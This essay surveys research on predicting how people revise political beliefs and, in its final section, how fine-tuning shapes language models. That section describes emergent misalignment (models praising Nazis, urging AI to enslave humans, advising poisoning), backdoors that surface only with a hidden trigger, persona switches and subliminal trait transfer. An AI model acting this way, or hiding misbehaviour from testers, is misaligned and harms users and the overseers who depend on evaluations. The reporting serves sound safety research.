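McGuire used probability theory to work out how far the conclusion should move. If two premises are independent, the probability that both are true is the product of their separate probabilities. A student who gives the first premise 0.8 and the second 0.5 therefore gives the pair 0.4. If a message raises the second premise to 0.7, the pair rises to 0.56, so a 20-point rise in belief in the premise should raise belief in the conclusion by 16 percentage points. The students' belief in the conclusions moved in the predicted direction, but by less than the formula implied. McGuire attributed the shortfall to a kind of inertia that weakens a change as it spreads to more distant beliefs.

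Part of the shortfall may come from the formula itself. The authority could also ban swimming because of dangerous currents, and a student who becomes surer about the pollution has less need of such alternatives. The psychologist Robert Wyer took account of them. With A for the claim about pollution and C for the ban, Wyer and Albarracin (2005), in *Belief formation, organization, and change*, give his version as:

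P(C) = P(A) × P(C | A) + P(not A) × P(C | not A)

Suppose the student thinks a ban has a probability of 0.8 if the water is dangerously polluted and 0.3 if it is not. Raising P(A) from 0.5 to 0.7 then raises P(C) from 0.55 to 0.65, or 10 percentage points instead of 16. In general, the change in P(C) equals the change in P(A) times the difference between the two conditional probabilities. In Wyer's *Quantitative prediction of belief and opinion change* (1970), this approach predicted changes of opinion more accurately than McGuire's formula.

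When people rate their beliefs from 0 to 10, Wyer's formula typically predicts their belief in the conclusion to within half a point, for fictional events as well as real ones. This is less useful to a forecaster than it sounds, because the formula requires knowing how likely the person would think the conclusion if the premise were true and if it were false. A forecaster who already knows both has little left to find out. The formula also shows only whether a person's beliefs are consistent at one time. If they aren't, it doesn't predict which belief the person will change.

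Asking people about their beliefs can make those beliefs more consistent. McGuire expected that people who stated related opinions close together would notice inconsistencies and remove them, which he called the Socratic effect. Wyer and a colleague confirmed it in 1972 by asking people the same questions twice, a week apart. Answers were more consistent the second time, but only among people who had stated the conclusion before the premises. People who began with the premises were already consistent in the first session, perhaps because it is easier to adjust a conclusion to fit premises than the reverse. Wyer and Albarracin also cite a study from 2000 that found the effect among Westerners but not among Asians. A forecaster who asks people about their premises may therefore make their conclusions more predictable.

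The wording of a question also affects which premises people use. In an experiment Wyer and Jon Hartwick published in 1984, people read pairs of statements such as "trucks carrying heavy cargo destroy highway paving" and "the weight limit on truck cargo may be decreased". They later showed signs of having connected the two if they had judged how likely the second was or how desirable the first was, but not if they had judged how likely the first was or how desirable the second was. People asked whether something will happen apparently look for causes, and people asked whether it is good look for consequences. Either way, they tend to use the first relevant thing that comes to mind. So Anna might draw on different beliefs when asked whether the charge will survive the next election than when asked whether it should.

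McGuire treated wishful thinking as a separate influence. His students also rated how desirable each statement would be if true, and they tended to give higher probabilities to the statements they liked. But this correlation may also arise because people find reasons to welcome what they expect to happen. When McGuire and Claire McGuire later asked people to write down whatever a possible event brought to mind, they found only weak support for either process. Albarracín and Wyer (2001) ran a better test, using an unrelated mood to change people's feelings about a behaviour. People who came to like the behaviour then thought it more likely to have good consequences, and also thought better of the consequences they considered likely.

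### Corrected facts and unchanged opinions

Wyer's formula helps explain why correcting a factual mistake often leaves an opinion unchanged. Americans, for example, greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the country. The political scientist John Sides reports in Good Authority that people in one of his surveys put the foreign-born share of the population at 28%, when it was 12%. One would expect people who learn the true figure to worry less about immigration.

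Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested whether correcting people's beliefs about the number of immigrants changes their attitudes to immigration. They ran seven survey experiments over 11 years, in which randomly chosen participants saw correct figures. Participants accepted the information, at least in part. In one experiment, according to the researchers' summary in Hot Air's *Americans vastly overestimate the number of immigrants* (2018), estimates fell by 6 points among people who saw the true figure and by 11 points among people whose own estimate the researchers explicitly corrected. But attitudes did not consistently change, either about the effects of immigration or about how much of it there should be.

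Suppose Ben is 70% confident that immigration should fall if more than a fifth of the population is foreign-born, and 65% confident if the share is smaller. If a correction lowers his confidence in the higher share from 90% to 10%, his confidence that immigration should fall should drop by only 0.8 × 5, or 4 percentage points. The share may matter little to him because he cares mainly about wages, or about whether newcomers learn the language. His opinion may even have caused his high estimate, since people worried about immigration probably notice it more. Researchers have had more success changing attitudes when they also gave people facts about who immigrants are. This improved attitudes to legal immigrants already in the country, perhaps because such facts bear more directly on what people care about.

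The muted response therefore does not show that people were protecting their opinions. A better test for motivated reasoning would be to ask Ben beforehand what he would think of immigration if the share were 12%. Suppose he said he would drop his objection, but after learning the figure and believing it, he kept objecting for a new reason. The original premise would then have mattered less to him than he claimed. Even this would not prove motivated reasoning, because people often misjudge what would change their minds.

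### Networks of beliefs

People's opinions are each related to many others, so some psychologists model them as a network instead of a single syllogism. Each opinion is a point, and a line joins two opinions if people's answers on one help predict their answers on the other, after accounting for all the other opinions in the survey. An opinion with many strong lines is central. If each line represents an influence, changing a central opinion should affect more of the network than changing one at its edge.

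In *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System Dynamics* (2021), Mark Brandt and Willem Sleegers built a computer simulation in which political attitudes and identities influence one another, then compared its behaviour with what researchers already knew about real belief systems. Reproducing known patterns shows that the theory is workable, but not that it can forecast what a particular person will do. Felicity Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt came closer to a forecast in 2022, when they reported that belief system networks can help predict where further changes are likely after one attitude has changed.

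The main difficulty is that researchers usually draw the lines from differences between people, while a forecaster wants to know how one person's beliefs will change. In Anna's city, supporters of the charge may also tend to support cycle lanes. If they support the charge because they support cycle lanes, talking Anna out of cycle lanes would weaken her support for the charge. But the two opinions could also be linked because one party favours both and the other opposes both. An observer could then correctly guess Anna's view of the charge from her view of cycle lanes, but changing her view of cycle lanes would not change her view of the charge. Including party membership in the network helps only if the survey measured it well and did not miss some other common cause.

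### Why opinions come in packages

The political scientist Philip Converse had drawn the same distinction in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). He used the word constraint for how well one of a person's opinions predicts the others. In the static sense, an observer who knows one opinion can guess another. In the dynamic sense, a change in one opinion makes the person feel that they must change another. Converse compared candidates for the US Congress in 1958 with a sample of the public, and obtained these average correlations:

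| Pair of opinions | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

If two people differ on both issues, we could guess that whoever is further left on one is also further left on the other. When his measure, gamma, is 0.53, this guess is right about 77% of the time, and when gamma is 0.23, about 62%. For the public's party preferences, the figure is 56%, hardly better than chance.

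Critics have replied that single survey questions measure opinions badly. If half the variation in the answers to each question is noise, two opinions with a true correlation of 0.5 will show a correlation of only 0.25. In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged the answers to many questions on each topic and found that ordinary voters' opinions looked much more stable and more closely connected. The objection is a good one, but noise can explain the gap between candidates and voters only if voters' answers were noisier. That is close to Converse's own view that many people had no real opinion on the questions and answered more or less at random. American voters have also sorted themselves more clearly into parties since the 1950s, so his low figure for party is out of date.

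Converse described three sources of constraint. The logical source is the weakest in practice. A person cannot consistently want higher government spending, lower revenue and a smaller deficit, but political opinions rarely contradict each other like this. The psychological source is a general value or outlook that makes opinions seem to belong together, such as a belief that people should look after themselves. The social source is politicians and writers, who combine opinions into packages that other people learn. Someone can learn that opponents of progressive taxation also oppose nationalising industry, without learning any argument that connects the two.

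If the source is social, packages of opinions should differ between places with different political histories, and they do. Ariel Malka, Yphtach Lelkes and Christopher Soto (2019) examined surveys from 99 countries and found that the familiar combination of economic and cultural conservatism was uncommon. More often, people with right-wing views on culture leaned left on economics. This counts against the idea that one set of opinions naturally implies the other. A psychological source is still possible, since a wish for protection could lead people to want both traditional morals and a generous state.

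### Following the party

If people learn packages of opinions from parties, their opinions should change when a party changes its position. Gabriel Lenz tested this in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using repeated interviews with the same people. During the American presidential campaign of 2000, the candidates disagreed about letting workers invest some of their Social Security contributions in the stock market. Voters who learned where the candidates stood seldom switched to the one who agreed with them, and more often adopted the view of the candidate they already preferred. Lenz needed repeated interviews because a single survey at the end of the campaign would have shown only that opinions and votes matched.

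In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) told some people that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Both statements were true, because Trump often took both liberal and conservative positions on the same issue. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people with little political knowledge, and self-described conservatives were the most likely to follow him in either direction. A forecaster who relied on the conservatives' description of themselves would have expected them to reject the liberal policies, and would often have been wrong.

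As in other party-cue experiments, these people may have been using the endorsement as evidence. In the University at Buffalo's *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?*, Diogo Ferrari describes a preregistered experiment testing whether people would rely less on such cues after a warning. He asked 798 American adults about eight policies, from the minimum wage to obscure budget reforms. Some people learned which party supported each policy, and some also read that parties occasionally back policies their own voters would reject on reflection.

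The cues worked, and on some of the obscure policies they reversed the majority position among a party's supporters. The warning reduced the effect of a Republican endorsement on Republicans by 13.8 percentage points. The corresponding reduction among Democrats was 6 points and less certain statistically, and the warning had no significant effect in some of the other comparisons. People who read the warning also became less confident that they could tell what a policy contained from the party behind it.

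Ferrari suggests that the warning works when people are using the cue as a shortcut, and fails when they identify strongly with the party. That is plausible, but the results do not test it directly. The warning was information about how far to trust endorsements, so a voter who only wanted to be right would also have given them less weight. Some participants may have done what they thought the researcher wanted. Even a strong party cue does not have a fixed effect for a forecaster to rely on, since a short paragraph can weaken it.

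### Alliances and principles

In *Strange Bedfellows* (2023), David Pinsof, David Sears and Martie Haselton go further than Converse and argue that political belief systems have no underlying principle. On their alliance theory, people first choose allies, favouring groups that resemble them, groups that share their friends and enemies, and groups they depend on. They then defend those allies in whatever conflicts arise, excusing wrongs their allies commit and stressing wrongs their allies suffer. They credit allies' successes to merit and blame their failures on circumstances, and do the reverse for rivals. The resulting opinions can look inconsistent because each was a response to a different dispute.

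Suppose Anna's party is allied with both the transport workers' union and the city's small shops. She may say that the union is right to strike because workers must be free to withhold their labour, and that a supermarket is wrong to close a branch because companies have duties to the public. An observer who knew who her party's allies were could easily predict both opinions, but could not derive them both from a principle about freedom. The theory also predicts that her opinions would change if the alliance changed, even if her general values stayed the same.

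That last prediction is the most useful one, because allies usually share some values, so researchers cannot tell the two explanations apart while an alliance is stable. The theory is weaker when applied after the fact. Almost any opinion helps some group, so a researcher who infers alliances from people's opinions can always make them match. To avoid this, researchers need to measure whom people regard as allies before asking about a new dispute. Values probably have some effect too, because they may influence which groups a person joins and when they leave.

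Hannah Arendt, a German-American political theorist, described almost the opposite kind of belief system. In a 1953 essay that she later added to *The Origins of Totalitarianism*, she defined an ideology as "the logic of an idea". In her account, which she based on Nazism and Stalinism, the ideologue accepts a single premise, such as that history is a struggle between races or between classes, and deduces everything else from it. If some classes are dying, whoever belongs to them is condemned, and a believer who accepts the first step feels obliged to accept the last. The believer interprets every event through the premise, so experience cannot interrupt the deduction.

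In the terms of belief revision, Arendt's ideologue has one premise so entrenched that whenever it conflicts with another belief, the other belief gives way. If political beliefs in general worked like this, they would be the easiest beliefs to forecast. Converse's figures suggest that few ordinary voters reason this way, and Arendt did not claim that they do. But her description also has trouble accounting for committed communists, who should fit it best. Until August 1939, communist parties across Europe had called for resistance to Nazi Germany. Soon after the Soviet Union signed its pact with Germany, they were condemning the war against Germany as imperialist. The British party removed its leader, Harry Pollitt, who had supported the war, and restored him after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. The theory of class struggle had not changed, and members used it to defend both positions.

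Arendt could answer that the real premise was that the party interprets history correctly, and that each new position does follow from it. But this makes the content of the ideology nearly useless for prediction. To predict what a loyal member would think of the war in October 1939, an observer needed to know what Moscow had decided. The few who left the party over the pact had presumably treated opposition to fascism as a premise in its own right.

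### Forecasting which messages persuade

David Broockman, Joshua Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested how well campaign professionals forecast other people's opinions in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They measured how far 172 messages on 21 issues moved opinion in large randomised experiments, then asked some 1,500 people who work in politics, and a much larger group of ordinary people, to predict the results. Both groups did barely better than chance at telling more persuasive messages from less persuasive ones. Ordinary people overestimated the messages' effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the professionals were not meaningfully better.

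This is less surprising given that supporters and opponents usually move by similar, small amounts. If every message on an issue raises support by between 2 and 4 points, someone who predicts 3 points each time will never be off by more than 1 point, but still won't know which message to choose. Random error in the experiments also limits how well anyone could have ranked the messages. The result therefore shows that professionals lack a skill they might claim to have, picking the most persuasive messages, but it doesn't show that the public's reaction is wholly unpredictable.

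People also do not seem to know when they have persuaded someone. *Changing Parties* (Lewis, 2025) reproduces a summary of an experiment in which Martin Naunov, Carlos Rueda-Cañón and Timothy Ryan paid more than 400 people to write messages meant to change political opponents' minds. Almost 30% of attempts succeeded, and 11% pushed the reader the other way. The unsuccessful writers thought they had been just as persuasive as the successful ones. Messages worked best when they took the reader's perspective or told a personal story. This suggests that writers cannot rely on their own sense of which argument is strong, perhaps because that sense depends on premises their readers do not share.

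### Simulating individuals from their earlier answers

Language models have made it possible to test a more ambitious kind of forecast, in which a program called a digital twin learns a great deal about one person and then tries to answer new questions as that person would. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an automated voice system to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion and family, and took it again two weeks later. In the revised version of the paper, the researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 different kinds of information about each person and asked it to predict that person's answers to 150 questions. They withheld those answers from the model and removed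 questions that overlapped with them.

| Basis of the forecast | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The second row is the simple baseline, which treats everybody as identical. Demographic details improved on it by only about one point. Interviews and earlier answers together improved on it by 13.5 points, about two-thirds of the 20.2 points needed to predict a person's answers as well as the person repeats them.

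A common way of reporting such results makes them look better. Dividing 72.8 by 79.5 gives 92%, but always choosing the most common answer scores 75% on the same scale. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives figures on this scale for the earlier version of the study, 83% with interviews and 74% with demographics alone. It also reports 88% for Twin-2K-500, another digital-twin dataset, in which 2,058 Americans answered hundreds of questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. Its unadjusted accuracy was about 72%.

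Most of the improvement seems to come from the information rather than from any special ability of language models. An older statistical method, which used demographic details and people's other survey answers, reached 72.6% after training on how other participants had answered the same questions. A smaller language model with similar training reached 75.2% when given the interviews and survey answers, but only 62.2% when given demographic details instead. Park and colleagues also estimate that the interviews directly state the answer to about one question in ten and provide a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model can infer that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Such inferences do predict answers from a person's other beliefs and circumstances, but they require less insight into the person than guessing their view of a new moral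 question.

Predictions of what people would do with money were much worse. Participants played five economic games with real stakes, deciding, for instance, how much to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, predicting the average choice for everyone gave an average error of 0.28. The model's error was 0.27 with demographic details and 0.29 with interview and survey answers about people's lives and values, so those answers did not help it predict how generous people would be. Participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

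Other recent studies show why a baseline is necessary. In *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025), digital twins of people who do online surveys answered questions on a seven-point scale. On the roughly half of questions where the model was confident, it was off by 0.97 points on average, which the researchers call a high degree of accuracy. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 4 would give an error of about 1.7, and 0.97 would be a large improvement. But suppose 10% answer 3, 20% answer 4, 30% answer 5, 25% answer 6 and 15% answer 7. Then always answering 5 gives an error of 0.95. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports this problem in predictions of personality. Many models had low average errors because they stayed close to how people usually score. Their answers reflected the individual in only a few cases, most clearly with the older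 model GPT-4.

Forecasts about groups have a similar limit. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) measures error as the share of answers that would have to change for the predicted distribution to match the real one. On new questions from a familiar kind of survey, the AI model's error was 4.5%, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model based on demographics and 5.6% for assuming that every group answers like its country as a whole. The groups differed so little from the national figures that there was little room for improvement. The AI model had a larger advantage in predicting whether one group would lie above or below another, with a score of 84% against 77% for the statistical model.

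Accuracy does not always rise in proportion to the amount of information about a person. When Park and colleagues removed 80% of each interview at random, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Reducing the interviews to bullet points lowered accuracy by less than one point. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) reports that summaries worked less well for Twin-2K-500, and proposes sorting what is known about a person into background, ways of deciding and preferences. Perhaps an interview repeats a few important facts in many forms, while a long list of separate test answers contains details that a summary loses.

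The simulations also help to measure constraint. Among the real participants, the average strength of the correlation between two survey answers was 0.12, so most people's opinions still do not fit together very closely, sixty years after Converse. In the simulations, the figure was 0.36 when the model was given only people's demographic details, and 0.21 when it was given interviews and survey answers. The correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 for real people and 0.57 for the demographic simulations. A model given only demographic details therefore makes people's opinions seem much more closely related than they are.

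### When allegiance makes forecasting easier

Demographic details can be of little value in these surveys even though party cues have a strong effect in experiments. Most questions in a broad survey concern matters on which parties have no well-known position, such as a person's job, health or religion, while cue experiments concern policies that a party has just endorsed. Knowing Anna's party should help most when the party has taken a clear position, she has heard about it, she feels loyal to the party, and she has not thought much about the issue.

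In those conditions, allegiance can make her stated premises a worse guide to her conclusion. Suppose she still accepts that the council should adopt any measure that cuts pollution and pays for itself, and that the charge would do both, but then her party comes out against the charge. Someone forecasting from her premises will expect her to keep supporting it, while someone who knows only her loyalty and the party's decision will expect her to oppose it. If she follows the party, the second forecaster is right. Her premises may still help to predict how she will explain the change, because she will have to give up at least one of them to be consistent.

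The second forecaster has an advantage only while the party's position is known and settled. If the party splits or reverses its position, its supporters become harder to predict than people who judge the charge on its merits. A loyal supporter may also reject the party's position on a subject she knows well. The interviews and earlier answers probably improved the simulations partly because they revealed such exceptions.

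The order in which an observer collects the information also matters. Suppose he interviews Anna a month after the party's announcement. By then she may have decided that the charge would not pay for itself, or that the council should also consider the cost to commuters. Her new premises imply her new conclusion, so she will seem to have reasoned her way to it. Only an observer who had recorded her beliefs before the announcement could see that her conclusion changed first.

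## Why training does not settle what a language model will conclude

Someone who interviews Anna only after her party's announcement is too late to record the beliefs she started from, but a language model's developers can keep every document they trained it on. Even with those documents, they often can't work out how the model will answer new questions, because many different rules fit the same training examples but lead to different answers on questions the examples don't cover.

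### Many rules fit the same examples

Suppose a machine turns 1 into 2, 2 into 4 and 3 into 6. The obvious rule is doubling, which would turn 4 into 8. But the machine might instead double the number x and then add (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3). The added part is zero for 1, 2 and 3, so this rule fits the examples equally well, but it turns 4 into 14. Infinitely many other rules fit too. Philosophers call this underdetermination, and it resembles Anna's situation, where she could repair the same set of beliefs in several ways.

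More examples rule out some of the candidates but usually leave a great many. If every input consists of ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 possible inputs. A training set that gives the correct yes-or-no answer for 100 of them leaves 924 unanswered, and there are 2⁹²⁴, or about 10²⁷⁸, ways to answer those.

How a model handles inputs it was not trained on depends on which rules its training method tends to find. The usual method starts from the numbers that earlier training left inside the model and changes them a little at a time, in the direction that most reduces the model's errors. The rules it finds mostly work well on new inputs, which is why language models are useful. But researchers only partly understand which rules the method tends to find, and a rule that is easy for it to find may not be one a person would think of.

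### Insecure code

The best-known surprising result came from Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit research organisation. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they collected 6,000 requests for code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. They used these examples to fine-tune several models, including GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time.

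The fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected. But when the researchers asked it about other subjects, it sometimes praised the Nazis or wrote that AI should enslave humans. It advised a user who was fed up with her husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave clearly malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions and 5.9% of a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. Researchers call a model misaligned when it behaves against its developers' intentions in ways like these, and Betley and colleagues named their result emergent misalignment.

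At least two rules fit the 6,000 examples: write insecure code when asked for code, or harm the user whatever the request. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports control experiments on what affects which rule a model learns. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment. Neither did models trained on the insecure answers when the users had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, so the effect of the same answers depended on the context. Training on only 500 distinct examples had little effect.

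Other models in the study wrote insecure code and gave malicious answers only when a trigger appeared in the user's text. Someone who tested them without knowing the trigger would have found nothing wrong. The choice of model mattered too. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave malicious answers less often than GPT-4o, and the smaller GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code.

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, particularly the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. It was sensible to ask beforehand, because people tend to think a result was obvious once they know it. Still, rating a described result is easier than predicting it, and a researcher who was surprised by the mentions of Hitler might have expected a milder change. The survey is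 good evidence that specialists did not foresee the result, but it doesn't measure how well they could have predicted it.

### Why training finds the broad rule

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set of incorrect answers caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct answers did not. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training was affected about as much as the ordinary one, so the misalignment was not simply due to a loss of safety training.

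The OpenAI researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives a score for each. They rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for incorrect answers, and it too became misaligned. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so they argue that broad misalignment must be easy to produce through training, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

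To look for such a representation, they used a tool that splits the model's internal state into 2.1 million features, and examined the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. The feature they named the "toxic persona" affected misalignment most strongly. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o behave maliciously, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. Training on just 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

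Other work measures more directly the tendency of training to produce the broad rule. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is more stable than misalignment confined to one subject, and that training reaches it more efficiently. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, varying the size of the training steps over time to look for a version that learned the advice equally well but behaved better on other subjects. They found no convincing case.

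Broad misalignment may not require malicious training data. When models were fine-tuned on chemistry answers that people had written on a question-and-answer site, even the answers with the most votes caused some broad misalignment, though the least popular answers caused more. Wang and Dupré la Tour's team found broad misalignment from human-written data only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

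The size of the effect also depends on details that seem unimportant. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models first seemed to recover after a few good examples, but that this apparent recovery was largely due to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers, and that the rate does not distinguish malice from a general loss of ability. The 20% in the original experiment applies to one set of questions and one way of scoring, so a forecaster should not expect the same figure elsewhere.

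### Traits that the data do not mention

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. The model then answered questions unrelated to birds as though it were the nineteenth century, for instance citing the electric telegraph as a major recent invention. Again, the examples fit two rules: to use outdated names for birds, or to answer everything as though it were the nineteenth century.

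In another of their experiments, the fine-tuning data consisted of 90 facts about a person's life and tastes, such as a love of Wagner. No single fact was harmful or enough to identify anyone, but together they matched Hitler, and the model took on his persona. A third model learned the kindly aims of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When told that the year was 1984, it switched to the murderous aims of the robot in the first film. Its fine-tuning data didn't describe those aims, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned earlier about the films.

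All three results make sense in hindsight. A person who found a list of old bird names might also guess that it came from an old book. But someone with only the list would have had to predict whether the model would learn about birds, the nineteenth century, or the habit of using old-fashioned words.

Subliminal learning is harder to explain, even after the fact. Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a second model on them. In one experiment with models based on GPT-4.1 nano, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different base models. The numbers apparently contained traces of the first model's internal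 workings that only a closely related model could learn from.

A person could therefore read and understand every training example and still not know that they would make the model favour owls. Whether the examples have that effect also depends on the model trained on them, much as the same newspaper report moved Anna and Ben in opposite directions.

### Whether an implanted fact spreads

A model that learns a fact does not necessarily learn what follows from it. The reversal curse, described in 2023, was an early sign of this. That year, Cohen and colleagues built a set of 5,000 changed facts to test for "ripple effects". For example, if a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, it should conclude that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The methods then in use, which altered selected numbers inside the model, often failed to produce such conclusions. Stating the new fact in the prompt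 worked better.

Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on documents often implanted deep beliefs, while editing the model directly failed to. They tested whether models used and defended an implanted claim, and whether models represented it internally in the same way as genuine knowledge. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world remained fragile and were represented differently from genuine knowledge.

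A fact taught through documents probably affects more of a model's other conclusions partly because the documents state many of the fact's consequences, so the model has fewer to infer. This explanation fits Shi's later finding that models could repeat an altered fact but usually failed to combine it with another one. To predict what a model will conclude from a fact it has learned, a forecaster therefore also needs to know how the fact was taught, how plausible it seemed to the original model, and whether the model will write out its reasoning.

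### Forecasting from a trained model

After training, a model's behaviour in one area can predict its behaviour in others. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) used questions from one area, such as medicine, to fine-tune five models to give unsafe advice or to flatter the user excessively. They then measured how often the same behaviour appeared in another area, such as do-it-yourself repairs.

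The two rates fell close to a straight line after the researchers converted each percentage into a position on a bell curve. On this scale 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The line has the form:

position in the new area = α + β × position in the training area

Suppose α is −0.5 and β is 0.6. A model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time then has a position of −0.5 for repairs, which converts back to a forecast of 31%. The forecast for repairs rises to 54% if the model gives unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, and to 76% if it does so 98% of the time.

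For a given pair of areas, roughly the same line fitted models of different families and sizes. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it on the fifth, it typically explained 94% of the variation in flattery but only 67% of the variation in unsafe advice. Some forecasts would have been badly wrong. For example, when the training area was extreme sports and the new area was medicine, one model had a slope of 0.16, while the others had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66.

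Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line without changing its slope. Restricting training to particular parts of the model did change the slope. A model processes text in a series of layers, and less of the unsafe behaviour spread when the researchers changed only the last three layers than when they changed only the first three. Flattery, however, spread almost completely in every case.

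Developers cannot use the method to get a warning before training, because they need the trained model's rate in at least one area. They also need the line for each pair of areas, which has to come from models already trained and tested.

### Forecasting before training

Several researchers have tried to predict the effects of training from the original model's internal state. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) compared a model's state under instructions to be evil with its state under instructions to be kind, and called the difference a persona vector. By measuring how much further the answers in a training set lie in that direction than the model's own answers would, they could predict how much training would strengthen the trait.

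Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that fine-tuning gives a model an evil persona. They ran the original model on the training examples and on 822 new prompts, and measured how far its internal state on each new prompt was from its average state on the training examples. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more malicious answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship.

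When Li and colleagues instead made a model behave badly by instructing it to adopt an evil persona, distance made no difference. They also rewrote bad advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, and this halved the rate of misaligned answers on average. These results count against the simplest persona explanation, in which training switches the model's whole character, but they don't rule out a persona that some prompts bring out more than others.

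The correlation overstates how well anyone could predict the answer to one prompt. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the result from the model layer where the relationship was strongest. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the original model's state and explained 20–50% of the variation. Both methods also start from data already known to cause misalignment, so they can't tell a developer whether misalignment will appear at all, which a developer wants to know before asking where it will appear.

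*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a forecaster could predict the effects of fine-tuning, using 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. For each combination of model, dataset and misbehaviour, the forecaster gave the probability that fine-tuning would clearly increase the misbehaviour, as measured by 200 multiple-choice questions. The test cases used the five strongest models and datasets that the forecaster had not seen.

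Leading language models did poorly when simply asked for a forecast. On a test where guessing would give 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour did slightly worse than chance.

A more structured method did better. A language model read a sample of the training data and scored how consistently the data encouraged each kind of misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined this score with three other numbers: the highest score for any misbehaviour, how often that particular misbehaviour had appeared after earlier training runs, and how often the model being trained had chosen the bad answers beforehand. The method correctly predicted whether the misbehaviour would increase 69.7% of the time. Given one case where it increased and one where it did not, the method rated an increase as more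 likely in the first about 80% of the time.

If the method recognises both kinds of case equally well, a 70% success rate still means that most of its warnings will be false alarms, because only about 22% of the original test cases showed an increase. Out of 100 combinations, it would catch about 15 of the 22 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 23 of the 78 others. It may still be worthwhile if checking a flagged dataset takes little work. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from ordinary training data, models usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit in open-ended conversations was unclear.

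This method relies on a reader noticing something wrong with the text, so it should have trouble with subliminal learning. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict effects of that kind. They averaged the original model's internal state over the training examples, added a multiple of this average to its state while it answered new questions, and took its answers as the forecast. The results for Qwen3-14B, one of their three models, were:

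| Preference that the data should encourage | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The method predicted some of the increase for Reagan but missed most of it, and it predicted an increase for New York, where the preference almost disappeared. Searching the data for keywords and asking another language model to judge the data detected nothing in any of these cases. The researchers tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result. If "best" meant closest to what happened after training, a forecaster could not have known which multiple to choose beforehand.

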